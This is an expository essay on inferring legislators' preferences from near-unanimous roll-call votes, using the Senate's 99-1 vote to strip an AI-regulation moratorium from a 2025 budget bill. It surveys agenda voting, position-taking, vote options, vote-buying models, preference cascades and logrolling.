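# Reading legislators' preferences from near-unanimous votes

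## Recorded votes and what they can show about preferences

In the early hours of 1 July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have discouraged states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Only hours before, the clause had looked as if it might survive, according to the children's advocate Jim Steyer, quoted by Brown and O'Brien in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the idea, voted with the 99, although he said that a compromise version could have "passed easily".

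Recorded votes are the main evidence outsiders have about what legislators want. Nobody can observe a preference directly, and politicians have reasons to be selective about which surveys they answer and how, so political scientists rely on votes instead, as Clinton explains in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* (2012). Preferences are especially hard to infer from a lopsided vote, which here means one in which at least 90 per cent of those voting yes or no are on the same side. Someone forecasting whether Congress will pass a federal law overriding state AI laws (preemption) could read the Senate's 99 to 1 vote as close to a verdict on the whole idea, or as the final step in a failed negotiation. Which reading is better depends on what the senators were choosing between and on what one means by a preference.

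### How Congress decides

Congress decides most questions without recording how each member voted. On a voice vote, the presiding officer asks supporters to call out "aye" and opponents to call out "no", then announces which side appears to have won. The Senate settles questions this way more often than any other, according to the manual of Senate precedents published by GPO, the federal government's printer. A division, in which members on each side of the question stand, also produces a result without recording names.

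The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026) describes the routine. Party staff email senators' offices about a bill, a system known as the hotline. If no office signals an objection, a senator asks on the floor for the bill's approval, nobody objects, and the bill passes within minutes. A single senator can stop this by warning the leadership of an objection, known as a hold. Clinton and Lapinski (2008) found that decisions without recorded names are so common that only 11.9 per cent of the bills signed into law between 1891 and 1994 had received a recorded vote in the House.

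A roll-call vote is one in which the chamber records each member's choice by name. The Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand one, which in the Senate means at least 11 senators. Senators who want a roll call almost always get that support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voting in the Senate* (2008), so a roll call usually happens because someone wants members' votes on record. For the House, the Congressional Research Service's *House Voting Procedures* lists voice, division, yea-and-nay and recorded votes. The House also handles much of its less controversial business under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Large majorities are routine under this procedure because leaders tend to choose it for bills they expect to pass easily.

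A contested bill in the Senate has to get through several separate questions, and a yes means something different at each.

| Question before the Senate | What a yes does | Votes needed | Procedural in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to proceed | Brings the bill to the floor | A majority, but usually 60 first to end debate on the motion | Yes |
| Cloture | Limits the debate that remains | 60 on legislation | Yes |
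| Motion to table an amendment | Kills the amendment at once | A majority | In form, though not in effect |
| Amendment, including one that strikes a clause | Changes the text | A majority, or 60 if senators have agreed on that | No |
| Final passage | Approves the bill as it then stands | A majority, or 60 if senators have agreed on that | No |

A vote is strictly procedural when it settles how or when the chamber will deal with a matter without deciding the content of the law. The clearest example is cloture, which ends a filibuster (prolonged debate that keeps a bill from a vote). A senator can vote for cloture and then against the bill, as Gray and Jenkins point out in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes* (2022). Motions to table are less clearly procedural. The Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2017) explains that a successful motion to table an amendment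 effectively rejects it, so a member who wants to defeat an amendment can vote to table it and tell constituents that the vote was only about procedure.

A vote to strike a clause is a vote on an amendment, and therefore on substance. The official entry for the July 2025 vote, which Bill Sponsor reproduces in *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), gives the purpose as striking "the section relating to support for artificial intelligence", with no mention of procedure. But members often vote to strike for procedural reasons. A senator may like a policy but think it doesn't belong in a budget bill, or may fear that a quarrel over one clause will delay the whole bill or lose it votes. That fear is strongest during a vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes on a budget measure with almost no debate, and the 99 to 1 vote took place during one. The tally records such a senator's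 vote the same way as the vote of a colleague who thinks the policy is wrong.

### Two options at a time

In a roll call, members can only vote yes or no on the motion or bill in front of them, as McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal note in *Measuring Ideology* (2009). A yes therefore means, at most, that the member preferred the consequences of a yes to those of a no at that moment. A member who preferred some other option to both cannot record that preference. The 99 senators were choosing between a budget bill with the AI clause and the same bill without it. Cruz had by then withdrawn the compromise, which would have cut the term from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, and no one was offering a separate bill that paired preemption with federal rules. The vote is indirect evidence of senators' views on those two alternatives, and the strength of that evidence depends on how similar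 they are to the options that were on the floor.

Political scientists usually represent preferences as positions on a scale, where a member's ideal point is the position the member likes best. In the standard model, a member with ideal point x votes yes when x is closer to y, the outcome if the motion passes, than to n, the outcome if it fails (|x − y| < |x − n|). The midpoint between y and n divides the yes voters from the no voters, so members on the same side vote alike, however far apart their ideal points are.

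A lopsided tally can hide a lot about legislators' preferences even when everyone votes honestly. In a hypothetical chamber, 100 members disagree only about how long to suspend state AI laws. Five want no suspension, ninety want three years and five want ten. A bill contains a ten-year suspension, and someone moves to strike it. Ten years is seven more than the ninety want, while no suspension is only three fewer, so they vote to strike, and the motion carries 95 to 5. If the same members then choose between a three-year suspension and none, the ninety get exactly what they want, and the five who wanted ten years prefer three to none. The three-year suspension passes 95 to 5. No member has changed position between the two votes, but a forecaster who read the first tally as opposition to any suspension would have been badly wrong about the second.

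Both votes were sincere, meaning that members voted for whichever of the two options on the floor they preferred. Strategic voting means voting against the option one prefers at one step to get a better result later or elsewhere. Suppose the chamber votes first on an amendment that shortens the clause from ten years to three, and then on whether to keep the clause. If everyone votes sincerely, the five members who want no suspension support the amendment because they prefer three years to ten. Only the five who want ten years oppose it, so the tally is 95 to 5.

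Members who look ahead will see that a ten-year clause would lose the second vote and a three-year clause would win it. The five who want no suspension now have a reason to oppose the shortening, in the hope that the clause stays at ten years and is defeated. The five who want ten years have a reason to support it, since otherwise they will get no suspension at all. The tally is again 95 to 5, but the dissenters are now the members who want no suspension rather than those who want ten years. Anyone who assumed that the dissenters voted sincerely would conclude that the firmest opponents of suspension were its strongest supporters.

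A Senate majority leader who is about to lose a vote sometimes switches to the winning side to keep the right to bring the question back. Clinton cites research by the political scientist Jason Roberts showing that these votes distort estimates of where party leaders stand.

No member casts a pivotal vote, meaning one that changes the outcome, in any of the invented votes. With a tally of 95 to 5, forty-five of the winners would have to change sides to produce a tie. The five who favoured a ten-year suspension will lose the vote to strike whatever they do, so joining the majority does not change the policy, and it may spare them an attack at the next election or earn a leader's goodwill. If four of the five join, the tally becomes 99 to 1 even though no member's ideal point has moved. Members who would have voted with the losing side if their votes had been needed, perhaps because of a private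 promise to a leader, can also vote with the winners because they were not needed.

### Four meanings of "preference"

People use the word "preference" for at least four things: a legislator's own policy view, the view that constituents and party induce, the position the legislator wants to be seen taking, and how the legislator would vote if that vote decided the matter. The last can differ from the other three. For example, a senator voting on a moratorium, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, might privately think that fifty sets of state rules would burden industry. The governor back home and most of the voters who care want to keep the state's laws, so the induced view runs against the moratorium. The senator would also like the parents who lobby on online harms to see a vote on their side. But if a five-year moratorium and the president's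 bill both depended on this one vote, the senator might well vote for the moratorium.

Clinton writes the ideal point estimated from votes as x* = x + p, where x is the member's true ideal point and p is the effect of pressure, and notes that nobody can tell from the votes alone whether p is present. This often does not matter for forecasting, since a senator who opposes preemption because a governor does will keep opposing it as long as the governor does. It matters when the source of the pressure may change position or lose influence, as presidents and party leaders do.

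The political scientist David Mayhew introduced the idea of position-taking. According to *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005), he meant publicly stating a judgment on anything political actors are likely to care about, and he argued that politicians are often rewarded for the position whether or not they achieve anything. Gray and Jenkins use the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, to illustrate the difference between taking a position and casting a decisive vote. The House passed the act on 21 March 2010 by 219 to 212, so it would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. In January 2011 a new Republican majority voted 245 to 189 to repeal it, knowing that the Democratic Senate and president would block the repeal, and it held similar votes for years. In 2017, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency and repeal was possible,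 the House was no longer willing to enact the sweeping version it had passed as recently as 2016.

Forecasters mostly need to know how members would vote if their votes decided the matter, because those votes determine whether close bills become law. An ordinary Senate bill needs 60 votes for cloture, so for a preemption bill they need to know whether 41 senators would refuse to end debate on its text. A 99 to 1 vote on a different text is only partial evidence of that.

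Evidence suggests that the gap between positions and decisive votes is usually small. Gray and Jenkins examined roll calls from the four Congresses of the Obama presidency and found that 582 of the 1,737 passage votes needing only a majority had a credible chance of changing the law. They estimated members' ideal points separately from these votes and from all the rest, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97. Senate Republicans were the exception, looking uniform when nothing was at stake but more spread out when the law might change.

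This is reassuring about members' general place on a left-right scale, but less so about any single vote, because a correlation of this kind mostly reflects where members stand relative to one another. If a whole party votes for a repeal that cannot become law, and a tenth of the party stops supporting it when it can, the scale hardly changes but the repeal may fail. Gray and Jenkins also put every amendment vote in the non-credible group, reasoning that an amendment by itself does not change the law, so their comparison cannot isolate votes like the one in July 2025.

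The kind of vote also affects what it can show about preferences. Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, found signs of party influence in the House in all but one Congress since 1877. They found the most pressure on procedural votes, votes on how the chamber organises itself and votes that define the party's public image. Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez (2023), in *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, estimated which members of the 21 Houses from 1973 to 2014 had different ideal points for procedural and final passage votes. In most of those Houses, members of the majority party were more likely to have the same ideal point for both.

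Swing districts had the opposite effect. In the eight or nine Houses where the effect was clear for each party, a district five percentage points friendlier to the other party's presidential candidate generally cut a member's odds of having a single ideal point by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.3. Lipman and colleagues attribute this to constituents, who press harder on members from swing districts than on those in safe seats. A recorded vote on one question is the poorest guide to the next vote when a member is caught between district and party, and these members often decide the outcome in a closely divided chamber.

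## Formal models of why legislators join a majority they disagree with

Legislators may vote with a large majority they disagree with because they are thinking about a later vote, because an audience is watching, because a leader has offered them a favour, or because everyone else seems to be voting that way. Political scientists and economists have modelled each of these motives. The models differ on how large a majority to expect and on how much an outsider can learn from it about legislators' preferences.

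### Looking ahead to the next vote

The theory of agenda voting goes back to Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969). Legislatures in the Anglo-American tradition compare two options at a time and drop the loser after each vote until only one is left, according to *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021). Farquharson worked out how far-sighted voters would behave with three options, and later researchers extended the analysis to agendas of any length.

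The three options are usually a bill, an amended version of it and the status quo. For example, a chamber of 100 members in three blocs might consider a bill that gives states money for school repairs, and an amendment that attaches federal conditions to the money.

| Bloc | Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 48 | Money without conditions | Money with conditions | No bill |
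| Watchdogs | 48 | Money with conditions | No bill | Money without conditions |
| Opponents | 4 | No bill | Money without conditions | Money with conditions |

The chamber votes on the amendment first and then on the bill. If everyone votes sincerely, the sponsors and the opponents reject the conditions 52 to 48. The watchdogs and the opponents then defeat the bill 52 to 48, and the sponsors get their last choice. Sponsors who look ahead see that the bill cannot pass without the conditions, so they vote for conditions they dislike. The amendment and the amended bill each pass 96 to 4, and the sponsors get their second choice.

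The two tallies are the same, but the second is better evidence of members' preferences. No vote follows it, so members who care only about policy have no reason to vote against whichever of the two remaining options they prefer, and 96 of them do prefer the amended bill to nothing. The majority in the first vote includes 48 members who would drop the conditions if they could. A forecaster who assumed that all 96 favored the conditions would expect a later bill removing them to get four votes, but it would pass 52 to 48.

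Agenda voting does not always produce lopsided votes. With blocs of 40, 35 and 25, the same manoeuvre gives a tally of 75 to 25. Far-sighted members also need not cast many votes that look strategic. *Sophisticated sincerity* (Austen-Smith 1987) showed that if members know one another's preferences and also choose which proposals reach the floor, their strategic votes look exactly like sincere ones. In the school example, the sponsors could write the conditions into the bill from the start. The opponents would know that an amendment to remove the conditions would fail, so they would have no reason to offer one. The only recorded vote would be a sincere 96 to 4 on the bill, and the record would not show that 52 members would rather drop the conditions.

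Whoever writes the proposals has a lot of influence over what the votes appear to show. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, fitting each to the policy left in place by the last vote. Even when the voters look ahead, she ends up with her favourite outcome, whatever the starting policy. The result holds when there are many possible policies to choose from, and it assumes that one person controls the proposals.

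### Voting for an audience

A legislator can gain from position-taking even if no later vote follows. Mayhew's account of it in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) is informal, but the logic can be written as a simple sum. Let s be what a member gains from being seen to vote yes, u the value the member places on the measure passing (negative if the member opposes it), and p the chance that this one vote decides the outcome. The member votes yes if s + pu is greater than zero. Someone who gains 1 from a yes vote and would lose 100 if the measure passed will still vote yes whenever p is below 1 in 100. When everyone expects a tally of 95 to 5, p is close to zero, so s determines the vote even if u is large.

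*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) draws the same distinction between two kinds of loss. A member who casts the deciding vote for a bad policy suffers the loss from that policy, while guilt about the vote, or anger from constituents who saw it, comes whatever the outcome.

The two considerations can conflict, and Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985), in *Farquharson and Fenno*, combined them by assuming that legislators work in two arenas. Inside the legislature, only the effectiveness of a vote counts, but voters at home reward the position as well as the result, so a member who votes strategically has to explain a vote that looks wrong. Their main case is the Powell amendment of 1956, which would have barred federal construction money for segregated schools. A northern Democrat who wanted both the schools and desegregation had a reason to vote against the amendment, since southern Democrats would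 vote down any bill that contained it, but constituents would have seen that as a vote for segregation. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the bill. Denzau and colleagues read the record as showing that some legislators voted strategically.

Later theory suggests that legislators' preferences about how they vote usually outweigh their policy preferences. Groseclose and Milyo (2013), in *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, studied legislators who have both kinds of preference. Under normal rules, which let members change their votes after seeing everyone else's, the only possible equilibrium has each member ignoring the policy and voting as if their vote could not change the outcome. An earlier version, by Milyo and Groseclose (2011), found the opposite for a chamber that votes in a fixed order, where a measure passes if and only if a majority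 wants the policy. They concluded that strategic voting, now rare in Congress, would become frequent if Congress adopted a fixed voting order.

Position-taking does not always lead members to join the larger side, because it sends each member towards the side that the member's own audience likes. *Congressional Vote Options* (King and Zeckhauser 2003) reports that senior members of Congress sometimes tell new colleagues to "always vote for the losing side". The advice is for members under pressure from both directions, since voters rarely punish someone for opposing a bill that passed anyway. Position-taking creates a near-unanimous vote only when almost all the audiences like the same side, or when nobody much minds a vote with the majority. Cruz's vote against the AI clause shows that at least one of the 99 senators in that majority did not oppose the idea.

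The evidence that fear of voters drives legislators is weaker than the theory suggests. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted according to their ideology 72 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to vote with district opinion when the seat was competitive, when they were free of term limits or when the media were paying attention, all of which should have made them more careful. There were some signs of party pressure, but these were not entirely robust. A senator may also care more about what a governor, a donor or a campaign group thinks of the vote than about what voters think, and tests based on district opinion would largely miss that.

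### Promises that a leader may not need

Party leaders collect promises from members who would rather vote the other way. King and Zeckhauser compare these promises to financial options, which let the holder buy something later without having to. A leader with such a promise can call in the vote if it will bring victory and release the member if it won't.

Their model case is Sam Rayburn, the Texas Democrat who was Speaker of the House for most of the years from 1940 to 1961. The House doorkeeper, Fishbait Miller, told a story in which members who had promised Rayburn their votes waited in the front row during a close roll call. Rayburn could follow the count and choose which of them had to vote with him, and the others could vote as they liked.

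A leader compensates a member in two parts for an option on the member's vote. Suppose a member would vote with the leader for a favour worth 10, and there is an even chance that the leader will need the vote. The leader can offer 3 now and another 4 if he calls in the member's promise. The member's expected gain is 3 + ½ × 4 = 5, the same as from an even chance of a favour worth 10. The compensation is seldom money. More often a leader promises help on a future bill (a form of logrolling), a campaign visit or an invitation to the White House.

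Leaders give up less with options than with the alternatives. A leader who buys votes outright in advance may make concessions for a losing effort, or for more votes than he needs. A leader who waits until the roll call has little time to find the members, and the last few can extort concessions from him. Members also demand more for a decisive vote. Marjorie Margolies-Mezvinsky, a Pennsylvania Democrat, cast a critical vote for President Clinton's budget in 1993 and lost her seat the following year.

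The model predicts that leaders will "win by a little or lose by a lot". If a leader is willing to call in up to five promises, he turns any loss by one to nine votes into a win, because each switch changes the margin by two. If he is further behind, he calls in none. The members he releases vote to suit themselves or their constituents, so he loses by more than if he had held them to their word.

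Expectations widen the gap because members follow one another. They learn about a bill from colleagues' votes, and a likely winner attracts attention and pressure. King and Zeckhauser draw a curve showing how many members would vote yes given the number they see voting yes. It has two stable points, a modest win and a heavy defeat, and a bare majority between them can easily slide towards either. Leaders therefore have a reason to sound confident. Before the 1994 vote on Clinton's crime bill, White House chief of staff Leon Panetta predicted a narrow win, which King and Zeckhauser interpret as an attempt to keep wavering members behind the bill. The House blocked the bill on a procedural vote that August, then passed a revised version later in the month.

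The House vote of 21 June 1990 on a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning shows members waiting for the result. The amendment needed two-thirds of the 431 members voting, so 144 noes were enough to defeat it. When the count reached 144 noes and 163 ayes, members applauded and exchanged high-fives, although 124 had yet to vote. Of those 124, 91 voted yes even though the amendment had already lost, and the final tally was 254 to 177. Among Democrats, 28 per cent of those who voted before the 144th no voted yes, compared with 73 per cent of those who voted afterwards. Republicans voted yes at a rate of about 90 per cent throughout. King and Zeckhauser's explanation is that Speaker Thomas Foley, who opposed the amendment, had collected promises to vote no as insurance and then released the members who made them.

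Agenda control cannot explain a change in the middle of a roll call, but the promises to Foley are a conjecture. Democrats who disliked the amendment but feared their constituents could have waited for the 144th no vote without promising him anything. Either way, 91 members voted for the amendment when their votes could not pass it.

King and Zeckhauser then looked at all 740 key votes that *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, picked out between 1975 and 1998. Presidents took a position on 475 of them. Leaving out votes that needed more than a simple majority, the president's side won 59.6 per cent of the time. It did better when the margin was small:

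- In the House, the president won 26 of the 34 votes decided by six or fewer, or 76.5 per cent.
- In the Senate, the president won by a single vote 15 times and lost by one vote three times.
- When the president's party held the House, the president won 19 of the 21 House votes decided by 20 or fewer.

Presidents' median House win was by 50 votes and their median loss by 69. A side that usually wins should normally win by larger margins than it loses by. All nine professional basketball teams that won at least 60 per cent of their games in 1999 had a larger share of big wins among their victories than of big losses among their defeats, but presidents showed the reverse pattern.

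Leaders can produce the same shortage of narrow losses without any promises, by keeping bills they would narrowly lose off the floor. *Gerrymandering roll calls in congress, 1879-2000* (Cox and Katz 2007) explains how. Put members on a scale from 0 to 100, with the middle member of the majority party at 35 and the middle member of the whole House at 50. If current policy is at 45, a bill on the subject will end up at 50, further from what most of the majority party wants. It would pass narrowly over the party's objections, so the leaders never schedule it and no loss is recorded. If current policy is at 55, a bill that moves it to 50 brings it closer to the majority party, so the leaders schedule it and win narrowly.

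Cox and Katz measured the majority party's advantage in the House on votes where most Democrats opposed most Republicans. The advantage was strongest from 1889 to 1910, when Speakers were exceptionally powerful, and from 1961 to 2000. They concluded that vote options, agenda control or both could explain it. King and Zeckhauser also accept that some measures likely to lose narrowly may never reach the floor.

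Neither explanation was designed for a 99 to 1 vote. King and Zeckhauser say their theory does not apply to nearly unanimous votes, because leaders buy options only when the outcome is in doubt. But the outcome can be in doubt until shortly before the vote, as it was for the AI clause. A leader who then released members from their commitments because defeat was certain would help to turn a narrow loss into a lopsided one. We cannot tell from the tally alone whether any leader did this.

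### Buying more votes than a win requires

Early coalition theories assumed that nobody pays for more votes than a bare majority. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed that a larger coalition can be cheaper if two buyers make offers in turn and the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition.

Suppose a legislature has nine members who don't care about the policy and will vote for whoever pays them more. A buyer makes offers first to pass a measure, and then a rival willing to spend up to W to stop it tries to break the coalition. If the buyer pays only five members, the rival needs to win over just one of them, since the four unpaid members will side with the rival for almost nothing. To prevent this, the buyer has to pay W to each of the five, because the rival will target whoever was paid least. With six paid members, the rival has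 to win over two, so W/2 each is enough.

| Members paid | Members the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | W | 5W |
| 6 | 2 | W/2 | 3W |
| 7 | 3 | W/3 | 2.33W |
| 8 | 4 | W/4 | 2W |
| 9 | 5 | W/5 | 1.8W |

Buying every member's vote costs little more than a third as much as buying a bare majority. In a chamber of 99 the difference is far greater, with 1.98W for every vote against 50W for a bare majority. In this model, a unanimous vote is a sign that members have no strong views and that somebody was ready to spend heavily on the other side.

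The result weakens if members dislike the measure. If each of the nine needs 30 to offset that dislike and W is 60, buying five votes costs 450, buying seven costs 350 and buying all nine costs 378, so the buyer buys seven. If the cheapest coalition costs more than the measure is worth to the buyer, the buyer offers nothing and the rival wins. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, also found that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for bare majorities was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) conceded the error in a reply and repaired the condition by also assuming that the winning buyer does not bribe every member of her coalition.

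Another weak point is the assumption that lobbies make their offers in turn. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected that nothing stops two interest groups from approaching legislators at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested both versions with students in Zurich. The students played the two lobbies, and a computer cast the votes of seven legislators for whichever side left each one better off. When the lobbies moved in turn, the first mover did buy supermajorities, and it usually bought fewer votes when legislators leaned against it. The most common number of bribes matched the prediction in all but one scenario, though the averages differed noticeably from it. When the lobbies moved together, most of the patterns still appeared, but the predictions were less accurate. Because the computer legislators had no choice,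 the experiment tests only how buyers behave and can't show whether real legislators sell their votes in this way.

Oversized majorities can also appear when a vote buyer has no rival. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff 2024) models a single buyer and a committee whose members would each lose a privately known amount, between 0 and 1, if the proposal passed. In a committee of three where two votes are enough, a buyer who bribes only two members must pay each of them 1, the most that either could lose, because both votes are decisive. If she bribes all three, each member knows that the other two may pass the proposal anyway, so a bribe of just over 8/27 is enough. Bribing all three therefore costs about 0.89 in total, compared with 2 for bribing two. In general, the buyer bribes at least about 50% more members than she needs, which means at least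 76 if 51 votes out of 100 are enough.

Dal Bó gives an extreme case of this logic. A developer wants three neighbours to sell a green space that they all want to keep, and the sale needs two votes. She offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour is better off voting yes whatever the others do, so all three vote for a sale that none of them wants. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies.

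Dal Bó finds that the trick stops being free once voters face consequences for the vote itself, for example because constituents are watching. It also fails if the voters can make binding agreements among themselves, which political parties help them do. Both conditions can hold in Congress, unlike in this committee. Cheap capture is therefore most plausible on an obscure provision that few people follow, and unlikely on a roll call that governors, parents' groups and technology companies are all watching.

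### Following the crowd

Members may also hide a view until enough others have shown theirs. The economist Timur Kuran called such hiding "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In a preference cascade, a few people stop hiding their views, which makes it safer for others to do the same, and public opinion changes quickly although private opinion has hardly moved.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard example in 1978, using a crowd that might riot. In a legislative version, all 100 members privately dislike a clause that their leaders support. One will vote against it alone, another will do so after seeing one colleague do it, another after seeing two, and so on up to a member who needs to see 99. Each no vote sets off the next, and the clause loses 100 to 0. If the member who needed to see one colleague instead needs to see two, only the first member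 votes no and the clause passes 99 to 1, even though every member's opinion of it is the same as before.

Cascades can develop in Congress because members can watch the running count and change their votes before the roll call closes. Party whips therefore bring committed supporters to the floor in the first few minutes to influence the rest. Dissenters have used the running count too. In a fight over the 1983 budget, Republicans unhappy with their leaders agreed to vote "present" on the next amendment, whatever it was. Mickey Edwards, one of them, recalled as many as sixty yellow lights on the voting board. The dissenters later switched to the votes they had planned to cast, but by then everyone knew how many of them there were.

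A cascade can reveal senators' real views or hide them. Senators may have disliked the AI clause all along and kept quiet while it had powerful backers, in which case the 99 votes are closer to what they really thought than anything they said beforehand. Or many may have liked it and gone quiet when opposing it became the safe choice. The tally is the same either way, but senators' statements from before the result was clear would help to tell the two apart, as would their behaviour when a similar proposal came up without a crowd on one side. Without such evidence, a cascade is too easy an explanation, because nobody can observe senators' private thresholds and some set of thresholds will fit any lopsided vote.

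The models lead to quite different readings of a 99 to 1 vote:

| Model | Margins it predicts | What a 99 to 1 vote reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda voting | Any size, depending on the blocs and the order of the votes | Which final outcome members wanted, given what they thought could pass. They may have preferred the option they voted down |
| Position-taking | Large when most members' audiences lean the same way | Which side was safer to be seen on. Little about how members would cast a deciding vote |
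| Vote options | Narrow wins and heavy losses for leaders. Near-unanimous votes are outside the theory | At most, that leaders saw no point in calling in promises. Some of the 99 may have been available to the other side |
| Agenda control | Narrow wins and few narrow losses for the majority party | That leaders could not keep the question off the floor, or did not mind losing it |
| Buying supermajorities | Near-unanimous when members care little and a rival can still respond | Weak views among most members, and possibly a well-funded rival |
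| Preference cascade | Near-unanimous in either direction, with small changes reversing the result | Either long-hidden opposition or newly hidden support |

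## Vote trading in theory, in the laboratory and in Congress

In logrolling, legislators trade support on one measure for support on another, or pack many members' wishes into one bill. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the theory, opens by quoting the political scientist Arthur Bentley, who in 1908 called logrolling "the most characteristic legislative process." A member who has made such a deal votes yes on something they would otherwise reject.

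### How a trade works

Suppose three members are deciding whether to build a bridge and a harbour. The table shows what each member gains or loses from each project.

| Member | Bridge | Harbour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Without a trade, each project fails 2 to 1. If A votes for the harbour in return for B's vote for the bridge, both pass 2 to 1, and A and B each gain 1. C loses 4, so the three together lose 2. If each project were worth 5 to its sponsor, they would together gain 2, although C would still lose 4. In either case, the record has two members voting for each project, though only one wants it.

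In *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, Miller lists the conditions for a trade between two members. They must disagree on two measures, and each must be on the winning side of one and the losing side of the other. Each must also care more about the measure they are losing and hold a pivotal vote on the measure they are winning.

A vote is worth trading for only if it is pivotal, so trades between pairs of members cannot explain lopsided results. Miller points out that larger groups can make deals even when no single member is pivotal. But a deal big enough to reverse a 95 to 5 vote is usually a package that many members help to write.

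Trading can also hurt everyone who takes part. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed this with an example in which three members vote on six proposals:

| Member | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by 2 to 1 and each member gains 2. Member 2 then agrees to oppose X, which member 3 hates, in return for member 3 opposing Y, which member 2 hates. Both proposals fail, so members 2 and 3 now stand to gain 4 each and member 1 stands to lose 4. Member 1 responds by trading with member 2 to defeat W and Z, and then with member 3 to defeat T and V.

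All six proposals have now failed, and each member ends up with 0 instead of 2. Each trade helped the two members who made it, but the third member lost more than either of them gained. The roll calls would show a majority against all six proposals, although a majority wanted every one. The three could agree to undo their trades, but each pair would then have the same reasons to trade again. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably benefits a legislature and that the danger comes when everyone trades all the time.

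### Promises between bills and packages inside one

A trade between two separate bills requires trust, because one vote comes first. If A votes for B's harbour, B then gains by voting against A's bridge. In *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (1988), Barry Weingast and William Marshall noted that a bargain may not last even if both sides vote as promised, because a later Congress can repeal a regulation that was traded for a dam, while the dam stays built. They argued that the committee system largely replaces such trades. Members seek seats on the committees that control the subjects they care most about, and each committee's power over its subject protects what its members have won.

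Members who expect to deal with one another for years have another reason to keep their word. Casella and Macé describe a model in which patient members honour bargains because breaking one would lose them support for their own projects later. The laboratory evidence is weaker. In experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, also covered in the review, participants voted openly on one another's projects in turn. They cooperated only partially and approved early projects more often than later ones.

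A package avoids the trust problem because everything in it passes or fails together. Weingast's *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (1979) uses packages to explain universalism, the practice of writing bills that contain something for everyone. Suppose each of 100 senators wants a project that is worth 10 to the home state and costs 8, and the states share the cost equally. Each project then costs every senator 0.08.

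A bill with 51 projects would win a majority. Each of the 51 sponsors would gain 5.92 and each of the other 49 senators would lose 4.08. A senator who doesn't know which coalition will form would gain about 1.02 on average. A bill with all 100 projects gives every senator 2 for certain, so they all prefer it and it passes 100 to 0. Yet if the Senate voted on the projects one at a time, each would lose 99 to 1, because 99 senators would be paying for a project that only one wants.

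The majority here is oversized because members insure themselves against being left out. This doesn't require the rival lobby that makes buying supermajorities worthwhile. The argument depends on the projects being worth more than they cost. If each cost 12, every senator would be 2 worse off with the full package and would prefer no bill.

Whoever assembles a package can also use it to pass things that nobody wants. Casella and Macé give the example of an agenda setter who takes a bundle that a majority supports and adds a clause that every voter mildly dislikes. In the 100-project bill, each senator gains 2, so the bill would still pass unanimously with an extra clause that left every senator 1.9 worse off.

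The economists Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia took this further by letting the agenda setter split projects as well as combine them. Suppose C in the first example also wants a project, a road worth 3 to C and −2 to each of the others. A bill with all three projects would leave each member worse off by 1 and fail unanimously. The setter instead writes three bills, each containing half of one project and half of another, with a different pair in each bill. Each bill gives two members a gain of 0.5 and passes by 2 to 1. Once all three bills pass, all three projects have been approved in full and each member has lost 1.

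American farm bills are a well-known example of a package. In R Street's *Amendments would take food-stamp funding out of farm bill*, Andrew Moylan, a senior fellow at the think tank, attributes the pairing of farm subsidies with food stamps to logrolling between urban liberals, who want the food stamps, and rural conservatives, who want the subsidies. In 2013 the House passed the two as separate bills, the farm programmes by 216 to 208 and the food stamps by 217 to 210, and no Democrat voted for either. A recombined bill passed the House by 251 to 166 in early 2014, with 89 Democrats in favour. This fits Moylan's account, though the comparison is rough because the separate food-stamp bill contained deep cuts.

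### Trading votes in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, ran an experiment in which they could observe voters' preferences and deals. They put 85 university students into committees of five, which voted on two issues in one version of the experiment and three in two others. Each student earned points when their side won an issue, and some issues were worth more to them than others. Everyone could see how much each issue was worth to everyone else.

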